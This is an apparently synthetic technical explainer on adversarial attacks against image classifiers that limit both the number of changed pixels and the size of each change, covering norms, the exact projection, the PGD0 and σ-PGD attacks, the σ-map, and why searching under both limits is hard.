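# Adversarial attacks limited in both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change

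## What does it mean to limit both how many pixels change and how much each one changes?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier deliberately alters an image, usually slightly, so that the classifier assigns the wrong label. Researchers study these attacks to learn how stable a classifier's decisions are under the worst possible change to its input, and they also train classifiers on attacked images to make them more resistant. An attacker who could repaint the whole image would always succeed, so every study has to limit what the attacker may change. Some studies limit the number of changed pixels but let each one take any colour, while others limit the size of each change but allow changes to every pixel. A smaller body of work applies both limits, and its attacks are usually called "sparse and imperceptible".

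### The classifier and the attack

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, called *entries*, for red, green and blue. In most papers, an entry runs from 0 to 1, the *image range*. Image files store the same values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so one step in a file equals 1/255 of the image range, or about 0.004. Two datasets recur in this literature, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 1,024 pixels and 3,072 entries each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and each photograph has 89,401 pixels and 268,203 entries at 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the widely attacked Inception-v3 network.

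A classifier f turns an image x into a list of scores (logits), one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A *loss* L measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61. Some attacks instead use the *margin*, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for instance, defines success as a margin below zero.

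Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *AutoAdversary*. Both use the gradient of the loss to guide the changes. The gradient with respect to the image contains one number per entry, the rate at which the loss rises as that entry grows. If an entry has gradient 2, raising it by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.02. This estimate is good for small changes but can fail badly for large ones. A *white-box* attack can use the model's gradients, while a *black-box* attack can use only the model's outputs.

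An attack adds a *perturbation* δ to the original image x, and the classifier receives the altered image x + δ. If the classifier mislabels it, the altered image is an *adversarial example*. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a *targeted* attack must produce a label chosen beforehand.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked images on which an attack achieves its aim within the stated limits. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. If a classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly and an attack then makes it mislabel 60% of those, the success rate is 60% and the robust accuracy is 36%.

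### Three ways to measure a perturbation

There is no exact test for whether a change is slight. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the formal definition of adversarial examples an ill-posed problem, because what a viewer notices is subjective, and researchers use norms as a stand-in. A norm condenses the whole perturbation into a single number. Take an image of only four pixels and this perturbation:

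| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *l0 norm*, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of non-zero values in δ. It equals 3 when counting entries and 2 when counting pixels, where a pixel counts as changed if any of its channels changes. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ does not change the count. The *l1 norm*, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.11. The *l-infinity norm*, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change, 0.05. The *support* of δ is the set of pixels or entries it changes.

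These numbers can vary independently. Adding 0.11 to a single entry gives the same l1 norm as the perturbation in the table, but with a smaller count and a larger peak. Adding 0.01 to each of eleven entries also gives an l1 norm of 0.11, with a large count and a small peak.

The attacker has a *joint budget* made up of a *pixel budget* k, with ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, and a *magnitude cap* ε, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The perturbation above fits a joint budget of two pixels and 0.05, but exceeds one of two entries and 0.05. The altered image must also stay within the image range. For an entry with value x, the cap and the image range merge into one interval, from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε), so an entry at 0.98 under a cap of 0.05 can fall to 0.93 but can rise only to 1. Merging them also makes an exact projection onto the limits possible.

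The valid range of pixel values matters when an attack changes only a few pixels. Modas tested a sparse attack that ignored this range, an l1 version of the older DeepFool method, on the VGG-16 network with ImageNet pictures. The attack fooled the network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of the new values were outside the valid range. Clipping them to that range cut the fooling rate to 13%.

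### The joint problem in three forms

One can fix both limits and do as much damage as possible inside them:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses this fixed-budget form to extend projected gradient descent, a standard attack that steps along the gradient and then returns to the nearest permitted image. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant in which the perturbation is a set of magnitudes multiplied by a mask that selects entries. For a targeted attack, the sign of the loss flips, and the attacker minimises the loss with respect to the chosen label.

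An attack with fixed limits either succeeds or fails on each image, and tightening a limit can only shrink the set of permitted perturbations. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) point out in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that if measured success rises when the cap on the size of each change is lowered, the cause is an imperfect search, because the higher cap already allowed every perturbation that the lower one allows. The same reasoning applies to the limit on the number of changed pixels.

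The minimum-count form drops k and asks how few changes suffice. Li and colleagues state it for targeted attacks, with t as the chosen label:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to the classifier labelling x + δ as t, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Modas gives an untargeted version in which every entry has its own lower and upper bound. These bounds can keep each value within the valid image range or within a narrower interval around its original value. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest number of changes in reasonable time on large images. Practical methods therefore find a set of changes that works, though a smaller set might also work.

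In the penalty form, the count moves into the objective. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, write it as

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖₀ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The weight λ sets the penalty for each changed entry. At λ = 0.01, changing one more entry improves the objective only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.01. For untargeted attacks, Zhu and colleagues replace the cross-entropy with the margin, cut off at zero so that pushing further after the label has flipped doesn't lower the loss. Choosing λ is difficult because no formula gives the number of changed entries that a given penalty will produce, and earlier methods found a workable value by trial and error. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) also penalises the largest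 change. Its attack adapts its strength to each image without a preset threshold, so it doesn't guarantee any particular cap.

To see how the forms differ, suppose that with each change capped at 0.05, fooling the classifier on some image requires changing at least 120 entries. A perfect fixed-budget attack fails at k = 100 and succeeds at k = 150. A perfect minimum-count attack changes exactly 120 entries. A penalty attack's result depends on λ, and if λ is too high, the attack returns the original image unchanged.

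Papers also report results differently because of this. Zhu and colleagues let every method run until it succeeds, report 100% success for all of them, and rank them by the number of entries changed. Imtiaz and colleagues fix k and ε and rank methods by success rate. Neither measure can be converted directly into the other. For example, an average of 165 changed entries isn't enough to work out how many images could have been attacked successfully with a budget of 100. Croce and Hein note that their gradient attack has to be rerun for each k, whereas an attack that searches for the smallest count gives the robust accuracy at every k in one run.

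### Why the limits were combined

An attacker who faces only one of these limits will push the other quantity to its extreme. To a first approximation, changing entry i by δᵢ changes the loss by gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at that entry. If only the size of each change is limited, the attacker therefore raises the loss most by moving every entry by the full ε in whichever direction increases it. If only the number of changed pixels is limited, the attacker does best by driving the channels of each chosen pixel to the ends of the image range, which leaves scattered black, white or brightly coloured dots.

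Croce and Hein argued for limiting both because of these two failures. They observed that pixels changed by a count-only attack usually have a completely different colour from their surroundings. In their opening example, such an attack changed only 0.04% of an image's pixels, but the dots were plain to see. Magnitude-only attacks leave no such dots, but they have to change every pixel and every channel, which Croce and Hein considered unrealistic in practice. Count-only changes resemble known faults, such as dead pixels, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windscreen. Croce and Hein thought that changes both few and faint could also occur in practice, but they cited no case.

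The claim that attacks limited only in the number of changed pixels are visible is the better-supported half of the argument, and other groups have found the same. Li and colleagues showed an image on which an attack succeeded by changing 0.15% of the entries when each could change by up to 128/255, about half the image range. The changes are immediately visible. Under a tighter cap, the attack had to change 4.36% of the entries in the same image, roughly 29 times as many. Heshmati and colleagues repeated in 2025 that attacks that limit only the count often produce visible changes.

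A second motive, separate from hiding the attack, is to learn which parts of an image the classifier depends on. A perturbation that covers the whole image reveals little about this. Imtiaz and colleagues argue that a short list of changed pixels is informative, and that controlling both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change makes the analysis cleaner.

Some attacks still limit only the number of changed pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lets each changed pixel take any value, as does sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that is the current standard test for few-pixel robustness. That is the right model for testing how a classifier copes with dead pixels or stickers. Limiting both the number and size of changes models an attacker who also wants the change to go unnoticed.

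### An objection to the uniform cap

A single ε for the whole image does not fully achieve that aim. Croce and Hein objected that it ignores the image's content. In a region of even colour, such as sky, almost any change is noticeable, so ε would have to be very small to hide it. In foliage or fur, the same small ε would rule out changes that nobody would notice. With caps of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, they found that some changed pixels still stood out, either against neighbours of another colour or against a plain background.

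Their remedy gives every entry its own limit, computed from the image itself. It has two aims: to leave untouched any edge that runs exactly horizontally or vertically, where a stray pixel is easy to notice, and to alter a pixel's brightness while roughly preserving its colour. For channel j of pixel i, they take the standard deviation of three values, the pixel and its two immediate neighbours, once along the horizontal direction (hᵢⱼ) and once along the vertical (vᵢⱼ). The local limit follows from the smaller of the two:

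σᵢⱼ = √min(hᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ).

The collection of these values over the image is the *σ-map*. An altered entry zᵢⱼ may then take only the values

zᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ,

where κ sets the overall strength and z must remain in the image range. (This λᵢ is a multiplier chosen for each pixel and has no connection with the price λ in the penalty form.)

In clear sky both deviations are zero, so σᵢⱼ is zero and the entry cannot change. On a clean vertical edge the values differ from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the minimum is still zero and the entry cannot change there either. In a textured patch with deviations of 0.04 and 0.09, σᵢⱼ is √0.04 = 0.2. With κ = 0.4, a value Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10, an entry at 0.5 may change by at most 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04. The square root enlarges small deviations, which allows larger changes in mildly textured areas, but it leaves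 zero unchanged.

All three channels of a pixel share one multiplier λᵢ, so they rise or fall together, which preserves the pixel's colour. If their σ values are equal, the channels keep their exact proportions, and the pixel becomes lighter or darker without changing saturation. For greyscale images, which have no colour to preserve, the rule simplifies to adding λᵢσᵢ to the pixel.

In Croce and Hein's opening example, an attack under the σ-map and one under a uniform cap each changed 2.7% of the pixels, but only the uniform-cap attack left visible marks. Their evidence consists of side-by-side pictures like these. Software measures of visual similarity would not settle whether people can see the changes either. Shirian and colleagues, who use two learned measures, LPIPS and DISTS, caution that a lower score does not support such claims. The σ-map attacks also succeeded less often than the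 usual attacks, on only 50–70% of images for standard models in 2019. Li, Zhu and Imtiaz and their colleagues all kept the uniform cap, which reduces the limit to one number that different attacks can share.

### Units that do not match

Comparing results across papers takes care, because the same symbols carry different units.

| Source | What k or the count refers to | ε on the 0 to 1 scale | ε in steps of 1/255 |
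|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | pixels | 0.1 and 0.05 | 25.5 and 12.75 |
| Zhu and colleagues | entries | 0.05 | 12.75 |
| Imtiaz and colleagues | entries | 1, 0.39 and 0.039 | 255, 100 and 10 |

The word "pixel" can mislead even where the method is clear. Li and colleagues state in a footnote that they call each colour channel of each position a "pixel", so their pixels are entries. Changing k entries can alter anywhere from a third of k to k actual pixels. Imtiaz and colleagues describe 400 changes on a 299 by 299 image as 0.15% of pixels, which is the share of entries. If all 400 fell in different pixels, they would alter 0.45% of them. Imtiaz and colleagues also warn that the reported success rates of SparseFool (the attack in Modas's thesis) and GreedyFool (a later greedy attack) rest on a count taken after averaging the three channels. They rescored the competing methods by entries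 before comparing them with their own.

Papers also state the cap on each change, ε, on different scales. An ε of 10 in the work of Imtiaz and colleagues, on a scale of 0 to 255, is tighter than an ε of 0.05 in that of Zhu and colleagues, on a scale of 0 to 1. An ε of 255 on the first scale is no cap at all. A cap of 0.05 equals 12.75 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, but an ordinary image file can hold only whole steps, so a saved image can use at most 12 of them. Heshmati and colleagues therefore round the perturbation at the end of their procedure.

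Some published comparisons also include methods that meet the cap only on average. Zhu and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier ones, SAPF and StrAttack, which do not control the largest change. They tuned both until the largest change, averaged over images, was close to 0.05. The averages they reported ranged from 0.050 to 0.071, so the perturbation must have exceeded the cap on some images. The counts printed beside those averages therefore do not come from attacks under the same limit.

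## Can a perturbation be brought within both limits exactly and cheaply?

An attack can keep every perturbation within both limits by correcting it after each step. Projected gradient descent does this by projection, which replaces the perturbed image with the nearest permitted image, as measured by the sum of squared differences over all entries.

Croce and Hein showed in 2019 that clipping a perturbation's entries and sorting its pixels once gives the exact projection onto both limits. Clipping moves any entry past the magnitude cap back to it, which is enough when that cap is the only limit. The limit on the number of changed pixels also requires choosing which pixels to change. Sorting makes that choice without trying every combination, which no program could do because there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

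### Deriving the projection

Let aᵢⱼ be the change that a gradient step proposes for channel j of pixel i, measured from the original value xᵢⱼ. The cap and the image range merge into one interval per entry, as before. Written for changes instead of values, it runs from lᵢⱼ to uᵢⱼ, where

lᵢⱼ = max(−ε, −xᵢⱼ) and uᵢⱼ = min(ε, 1 − xᵢⱼ).

This interval always contains zero, because an unchanged entry breaks neither limit.

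Without the pixel budget, the nearest permitted perturbation would come from clipping each entry to its interval:

cᵢⱼ = max(lᵢⱼ, min(aᵢⱼ, uᵢⱼ)).

With the budget, at most k pixels may take their clipped changes, and all the others must go back to their original values. For a pixel that goes back, the squared distance from the proposal is the sum of aᵢⱼ² over its three channels. For a pixel that takes its clipped change, it is the sum of (aᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)². The *gain* of pixel i is the difference between the two:

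φᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ² − Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)².

Now fix any support S of at most k pixels. The total squared distance between the proposal and the best perturbation on that support is

Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ² − Σ φᵢ, with the second sum running over the pixels in S.

The first term is the same for every support, so the nearest perturbation has the support with the largest total gain, which consists of the k pixels with the largest individual gains. A gain is never negative, because clipping an entry never leaves it farther from the proposal than setting it to zero would. If fewer than k pixels have a positive gain, the projection changes only those.

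The derivation works because the pixels are independent once the set of changed pixels is fixed. Clipping one pixel doesn't change the range allowed for the others, and the squared distance is a sum over pixels.

This result was known in optimisation before anyone used it for attacks. *Sparse Approximation via Penalty Decomposition Methods* (Lu and Zhang, 2012) proves it for any objective that is a sum of separate terms, one per variable, provided each variable has its own set of permitted values and that set includes zero. The solution is to optimise each variable alone and keep the r variables that improve the objective most. Any other solution with at most r changes must leave out one of these variables for each variable it changes outside the chosen r, and the one left out improves the objective at least as much. *Penalty Decomposition Methods for L0-Norm Minimization* (2010) cont

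ains the same result. Both papers' variables are single numbers, but the argument also holds when each variable is a pixel with three channels.

Their proof doesn't require the permitted values to form an interval. An attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file could therefore allow only whole steps of 1/255, move each entry to the nearest permitted step, and compute the gains from those values. The projection would still be exact, and the perturbation wouldn't need rounding afterwards. Lu and Zhang also cover the penalty form, where one keeps every variable whose improvement is at least the penalty for changing it, without sorting.

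For a 299 by 299 ImageNet picture, the projection only requires clipping 268,203 values and sorting 89,401 gains. This is much less computation than a large network's gradient requires.

### Why the order of operations matters

Keeping the k pixels with the largest proposed changes and then clipping those changes can select the wrong pixels in a colour image. For example, suppose ε = 0.1, k = 1, and the image range leaves enough room for every change.

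| Pixel | Proposed change | Squared distance if left unchanged | Clipped change | Squared distance if clipped | Gain φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.81 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| B | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.48 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Pixel A has the larger proposed change, so the shortcut keeps A, which gives a total squared distance of 0.64 + 0.48 = 1.12. Keeping B gives 0.81 + 0.27 = 1.08, so B is the correct choice. The cap removes most of A's single large change, whereas B can use the full 0.1 in all three channels.

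Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, derive the same projection for a limit on the number of changed entries, and their formula explains the reversal. An entry contributes a² to the gain if its proposed change a fits inside its interval, and 2ac − c² if clipping reduces the change to c. The contribution therefore grows with the square of the proposed change up to the cap, but only linearly beyond it. A's red channel contributes 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.17, and each of B's channels contributes 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.07.

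Counting entries instead of pixels can also change the answer. With a budget of one entry, A's red channel wins by 0.17 to 0.07.

Clipping first and then keeping the largest clipped changes causes the opposite error. Suppose two pixels of a grey-scale image have proposed changes of 0.9 and 0.2, again with ε = 0.1 and k = 1. Both changes are clipped to 0.1, so a program that breaks ties by position may keep either one. Keeping the first gives a gain of 0.17 and leaves a squared distance of 0.68, while keeping the second gives a gain of only 0.03 and leaves 0.82.

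Wang and colleagues describe their method in words as clipping first and then applying the count limit, which would produce this tie if implemented literally. Their formula avoids the error because it ranks entries by a quantity that still depends on the unclipped proposal. However, it keeps every entry whose score is at least the k-th largest, so if two entries share that score, it can exceed the budget by one. Keeping either of the tied entries gives a nearest point, but the program has to pick one.

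Ranking changes by size and then clipping them is exact when there is a single channel, every entry has the same cap and there is no image-range limit. The gain is then a² for changes up to ε and 2ε|a| − ε² for larger ones. Both expressions rise with |a|, so the largest changes also have the largest gains. *Reservoir Zero-Coordinatewise Projected Subspace Search for Minimization Over Sparse Symmetric Sets* (Kimiaei, Shabani and Breuss, 2026) includes this kind of cap, a "centred box", among the *symmetric sets*. Swapping any two entries of a point in such a set gives another point in the set, so every entry has the same allowed range.

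The image range breaks this symmetry even in a grey-scale image. With ε = 0.1, consider a pixel at 0.98 with a proposed rise of 0.5 and another at 0.5 with a proposed rise of 0.2. The first can rise by only 0.02, so its gain is 2 × 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.0004 = 0.0196. The second can rise by the full 0.1, so its gain is 0.03. Ranking by the size of the proposed change wrongly selects the first pixel, even though the second has the larger gain. Real images contain many nearly white and nearly black pixels, so an attack should compute the gains even when there is only one channel.

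Efficient projection doesn't make the attack itself easy. Mousavi, Kimiaei and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient penalty decomposition algorithm for minimization over sparse symmetric sets*, describe efficient projection rules for sets that combine a count limit with limits such as boxes, yet minimising a general function over those sets remains NP-hard. The squared distance minimised in projection splits into one term per pixel, but a neural network's loss doesn't, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. A linear classifier is an exception. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, consider one whose inputs are all 0 or 1, where an attacker who knows the weights finds the best attack by flipping the k inputs that help most.

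### PGD0, the attack built on the projection

Croce and Hein turned the projection into a white-box attack called PGD0. It starts from the original image, x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and repeats two operations for a fixed number of iterations:

z⁽ᵗ⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + η ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

x⁽ᵗ⁾ = Pₖ(z⁽ᵗ⁾).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, η is the step size and Pₖ is the projection with pixel budget k. Dividing the gradient by its l1 norm makes the absolute changes in every step add up to η, however steep the loss is. It also preserves the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, which the projection uses to rank the pixels. Attacks that limit only the size of each change often use just the sign of each gradient entry. A first step of that kind would change nearly every entry by the same amount, so most of the gains would tie.

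In Croce and Hein's published tests of PGD0, each entry's interval is the whole image range, so the attack limits the number of changed pixels but not the size of each change. Replacing that interval with the merged one imposes both limits, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The support, meaning the set of changed pixels, can move between iterations. For example, an image has three grey pixels in the middle of the range, with k = 1, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.2. If the first gradient is (2, −1, 1), its l1 norm is 4 and the step is (0.1, −0.05, 0.05). The projection keeps the first pixel's change of 0.1 and resets the other two. If the gradient at this new image is (0.5, −3, 0.5), the next step is (0.025, −0.15, 0.025), which brings the proposed changes from the original image to (0.125, −0.15, 0.025). The gains are 0.015, 0.02 and about 0.0006, so the projection now keeps the second pixel,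 with a change of −0.1, and returns the first to its original value.

The step size affects which pixels the attack selects, even though each projection is exact. The projection finds the permitted image nearest to the proposal, which need not be the permitted image with the highest loss. Suppose the proposals for pixels A and B in the table are a multiple of the gradient. With a step ten times shorter, they become (0.09, 0, 0) and (0.04, 0.04, 0.04), which both fit under the cap of 0.1. The gains are now 0.0081 for A and 0.0048 for B, so the projection keeps A. But by a linear estimate, moving every useful channel by the full 0.1 would raise the loss more for B (in proportion to 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12) than for A (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). As the step grows, the term 2ac outweighs c², and the ranking by gain approaches the ranking by estimated loss.

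Researchers have run PGD0 with very different settings. Croce and Hein evaluated it with 20 iterations and 10 random restarts. To train a classifier on CIFAR-10, they used 10 iterations per image and a step size of 30,000/255, or about 118, which averages 0.04 per entry. For their 2022 comparison, Croce and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations with a step size that averaged 0.5 per entry on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. They still found PGD0 unreliable for measuring robustness to few-pixel attacks and attributed this to the discrete structure of the count limit.

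PGD0 is fast. In Croce and Hein's 2019 timings, one run took 0.19 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 13 seconds on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine merged classes and 50,176 pixels per image. CornerSearch, their black-box attack based on sampling, took 3.6 and 953 seconds. However, the PGD0 times cover only a single value of k.

The attacker has to fix k before the run, because the projection uses it in every iteration to decide which pixels keep their changes. A different k can lead to a different series of images, so the attacker can't infer the result at k = 10 from a run at k = 20. Croce and Hein therefore ran PGD0 separately for ten values of k between 1 and 20 on CIFAR-10. Ten runs at 0.19 seconds each take about 1.9 seconds per image, compared with 1.0 second for SparseFool, which needs only one run.

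### The version with local limits

Croce and Hein's *σ-PGD* uses the same loop, but its projection enforces the σ-map, which limits each entry based on the surrounding texture. For grey-scale images, the only difference is the interval, which runs from max(−κσᵢ, −xᵢ) to min(κσᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). In colour images, the three channels of a pixel must share one multiplier λᵢ, so the projection has to find the best multiplier for each pixel instead of clipping the channels separately.

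If pixel i takes the multiplier λᵢ, channel j changes by λᵢσᵢⱼxᵢⱼ. The squared distance from the proposal is then a quadratic function of a single unknown, with its minimum at

λᵢ′ = Σⱼ σᵢⱼxᵢⱼaᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (σᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)².

The permitted multipliers run from −κ to κ, and the image range may narrow that interval. The distance increases on either side of its minimum, so clipping λᵢ′ to the interval gives the best permitted value. Each pixel's gain is then measured at this value relative to leaving the pixel unchanged, and the projection keeps the k pixels with the largest gains, as before.

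For example, suppose a pixel has the values (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), with σ = 0.2 in every channel and κ = 0.4. Its channels can change only in the proportions (0.1, 0.08, 0.04). If the gradient step gives a proposed change of (0.05, 0.02, 0), the best multiplier is 0.0066 / 0.018, or about 0.37, which is within the limit κ. The projected change is roughly (0.037, 0.029, 0.015). Blue rises even though the gradient step didn't change it, because all three channels have to move together. A channel whose original value is 0 cannot change, since the rule multiplies that value.

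A perturbation can meet both limits exactly and still be easy to see. Croce and Hein found that σ-PGD produced more visible changes than the σ-map version of CornerSearch at the same κ. σ-PGD always used the full budget of k pixels, while CornerSearch mostly used only a few. They also suspected that σ-PGD raises the loss by making one pixel lighter and its neighbour darker. Reducing κ from 0.4 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 made the changes less visible, but the attack succeeded less often.

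## Why is an attack harder to find under both limits than under either one?

Adding a second limit can lower an attack's success rate in two ways. On some images, no successful perturbation satisfies both limits. On others, one still exists, but the attack doesn't find it.

A reported success rate depends on both how many images have a successful perturbation and how often the attack finds one. Suppose that 80 of 100 images have a successful perturbation under a pixel budget alone, and an attack finds one for 60 of them. With a magnitude cap added, 50 images still have one, and the attack finds it for 25. The success rate falls from 60% to 25%, but a reader can't tell from those rates alone that the share of vulnerable images the attack misses has risen from a quarter to half.

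No algorithm can successfully attack the 30 images that stopped being vulnerable, but a better search could succeed on some of the 25 that the attack missed.

### A linear model, where the search never fails

Suppose the linear estimate of the rise in loss, gᵢδᵢ for each changed entry, were exact, and ignore the image range. Each entry then adds at most ε|gᵢ|, which it does when it moves by the full cap in the helpful direction, and at most k entries can contribute. The best joint attack therefore gains

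ε × (the sum of the k largest gradient magnitudes).

In a hypothetical image with eight entries, the gradient magnitudes are 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, and the label changes once the loss rises by 3.9.

| Entries changed | Sum of their gradient magnitudes | Smallest cap that gives a gain of 3.9 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.118 |
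| 6 | 36 | 0.108 |
| 7 | 38 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.098 |

If each entry can change by up to ε = 1, changing the strongest one alone gives a gain of 10, which is more than enough. At ε = 0.2, two entries give only 3.6, so the attacker needs three, which give 4.8. At ε = 0.1, seven entries give 3.8, so the attacker needs all eight. At ε = 0.05, all eight give only 2.0, so no attack succeeds.

An attack on this image can succeed by changing three entries with no cap on the size of each change, or by changing any number of entries by at most 0.1 each. Under both limits, the attack can gain only 2.4, so the image is safe. Halving the cap from 0.2 to 0.1 more than doubles the number of entries an attack must change, from three to eight, because each additional entry has a smaller gradient than the ones before it.

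For a linear model, an attacker can find the best perturbation by sorting the gradient magnitudes. With several classes, an untargeted attack repeats the sort for each wrong label, using the gradient of the difference between that label's score and the correct label's score. This search always finds a successful perturbation if the limits permit one, so the attack succeeds less often under both limits only because they permit fewer perturbations. For an untargeted attack, the search itself can therefore be difficult only if the model is nonlinear.

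Modas's SparseFool attack approximates the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, by a flat plane. It moves the entry with the largest weight until the image reaches the plane or the entry reaches its bound, then continues with the next largest weight. Modas expected one pass to be enough, but in many cases the altered image didn't fool the classifier, because the real boundary is flat only locally. SparseFool therefore recomputes the plane and repeats these steps.

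The linear model also predicts that the attacker can change fewer and fewer entries as the cap loosens, until one entry is enough. On 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-101 network, Modas found that SparseFool's count stopped falling at a cap of about 25/255. Either the true minimum levels off there, or SparseFool misses sparser perturbations. The second explanation is plausible because SparseFool often changes more pixels than necessary. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10 without a cap, it changed a median of 12 pixels, compared with two for CornerSearch.

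An attack can be harder to find simply because fewer perturbations succeed. In the example above, the eight entries form 56 sets of three. At ε = 0.4, 51 of those sets reach the required gain, but only eight do at 0.2, two at 0.17 and none at 0.1. An attacker who picked a set at random would therefore succeed on the first attempt about 91% of the time at 0.4 and 14% of the time at 0.2. Sorting the entries finds the best set directly in this linear example, but it is not guaranteed to do so when the model is nonlinear.

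### One box for every choice of pixels

For a fixed support, meaning the set of entries allowed to change, the permitted perturbations form a box. Each entry in the support can vary within its own interval, and every other entry stays at zero. Under both limits, the full set of permitted perturbations is the union of these boxes, one per support. Every box contains the zero perturbation, which leaves the original image unchanged. With only a magnitude cap, the permitted perturbations form a single box.

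A tighter cap on the size of each change forces the attacker to change more pixels, which increases the number of possible supports (sets of pixels to change). On a CIFAR-10 image, raising the pixel budget from 10 to 100 increases the number of supports of that size from about 3 × 10²³ to about 8 × 10¹⁴⁰. The attacker can't try them all, but this doesn't make the problem hard by itself, since the linear model has just as many supports and sorting still solves it. A larger number of supports may also include more that produce a successful attack.

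The set of permitted perturbations is hard to search more because of its shape than its size. With two entries, k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the perturbations (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are both permitted, but the point halfway between them, (0.05, 0.05), is not, because it changes two entries. A set is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so this set is not convex, while the set defined by a magnitude cap alone is. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives convexity as the reason researchers have studied limits on size more than limits on count.

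When the set of allowed perturbations isn't convex, a search can get stuck even if the loss is linear. Suppose an attacker may change only one of two entries, by at most 0.1, and the entries have gradients of 10 and 8. The current perturbation is (0, 0.1), with a gain of 0.8, while the best is (0.1, 0), with a gain of 1.0. To get there without breaking the one-entry limit, the attacker must first return the second entry to zero, which loses the whole gain. A search that accepts only small improving steps therefore stays at 0.8. Sorting avoids this problem by comparing the two entries directly.

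The same trap exists when only the number of pixels is limited, since the boxes differ only in having longer sides. Capping the size of each change adds a separate difficulty, because an attacker learns less from changing one pixel at a time. If an entry in the linear example may move by 1, changing the strongest entry alone flips the label. At a cap of 0.1, changing that entry achieves only 1.0 of the 3.9 needed, and the effects of the fifth and sixth entries differ by just 0.1. In a nonlinear model, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed, and this interaction can easily exceed 0.1 and reverse the ranking.

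Changing more pixels also creates more interactions between pairs of pixels, which testing pixels individually doesn't reveal. Two changed pixels form one pair, and 20 form 190. If each interaction is proportional to the product of the two changes, reducing every change from 1 to 0.1 makes each interaction a hundred times smaller. The 190 interactions can still add up to 1.9 times the original one if they all act in the same direction, but the total is much smaller if they mostly cancel out.

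Croce and Hein's 2019 results fit this account. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, with up to 10 changed pixels and no limit on the size of each change, CornerSearch, which ranks pixels by testing each one alone, reduced robust accuracy to 2.2%, and PGD0 reduced it to 7.0%. With up to 100 changed pixels and local size limits from the σ-map, CornerSearch reduced robust accuracy only to 52.4%, while the gradient attack σ-PGD reduced it to 27.6%. CornerSearch must therefore have missed a permitted perturbation on at least 24.8% of the test images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the size limits, because the pixel limit also rose from 10 to 100, which gave CornerSearch's sampling many more combinations to cover.

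A tighter cap also helps the search in one respect. Twenty changes of 0.05 add up to the same total change as a single change of 1, but they move the image a Euclidean distance of only √20 × 0.05, or about 0.22, instead of 1. Gradients usually predict the loss better over shorter distances, so the linear ranking may become more reliable even though the attacker has to rank more pixels.

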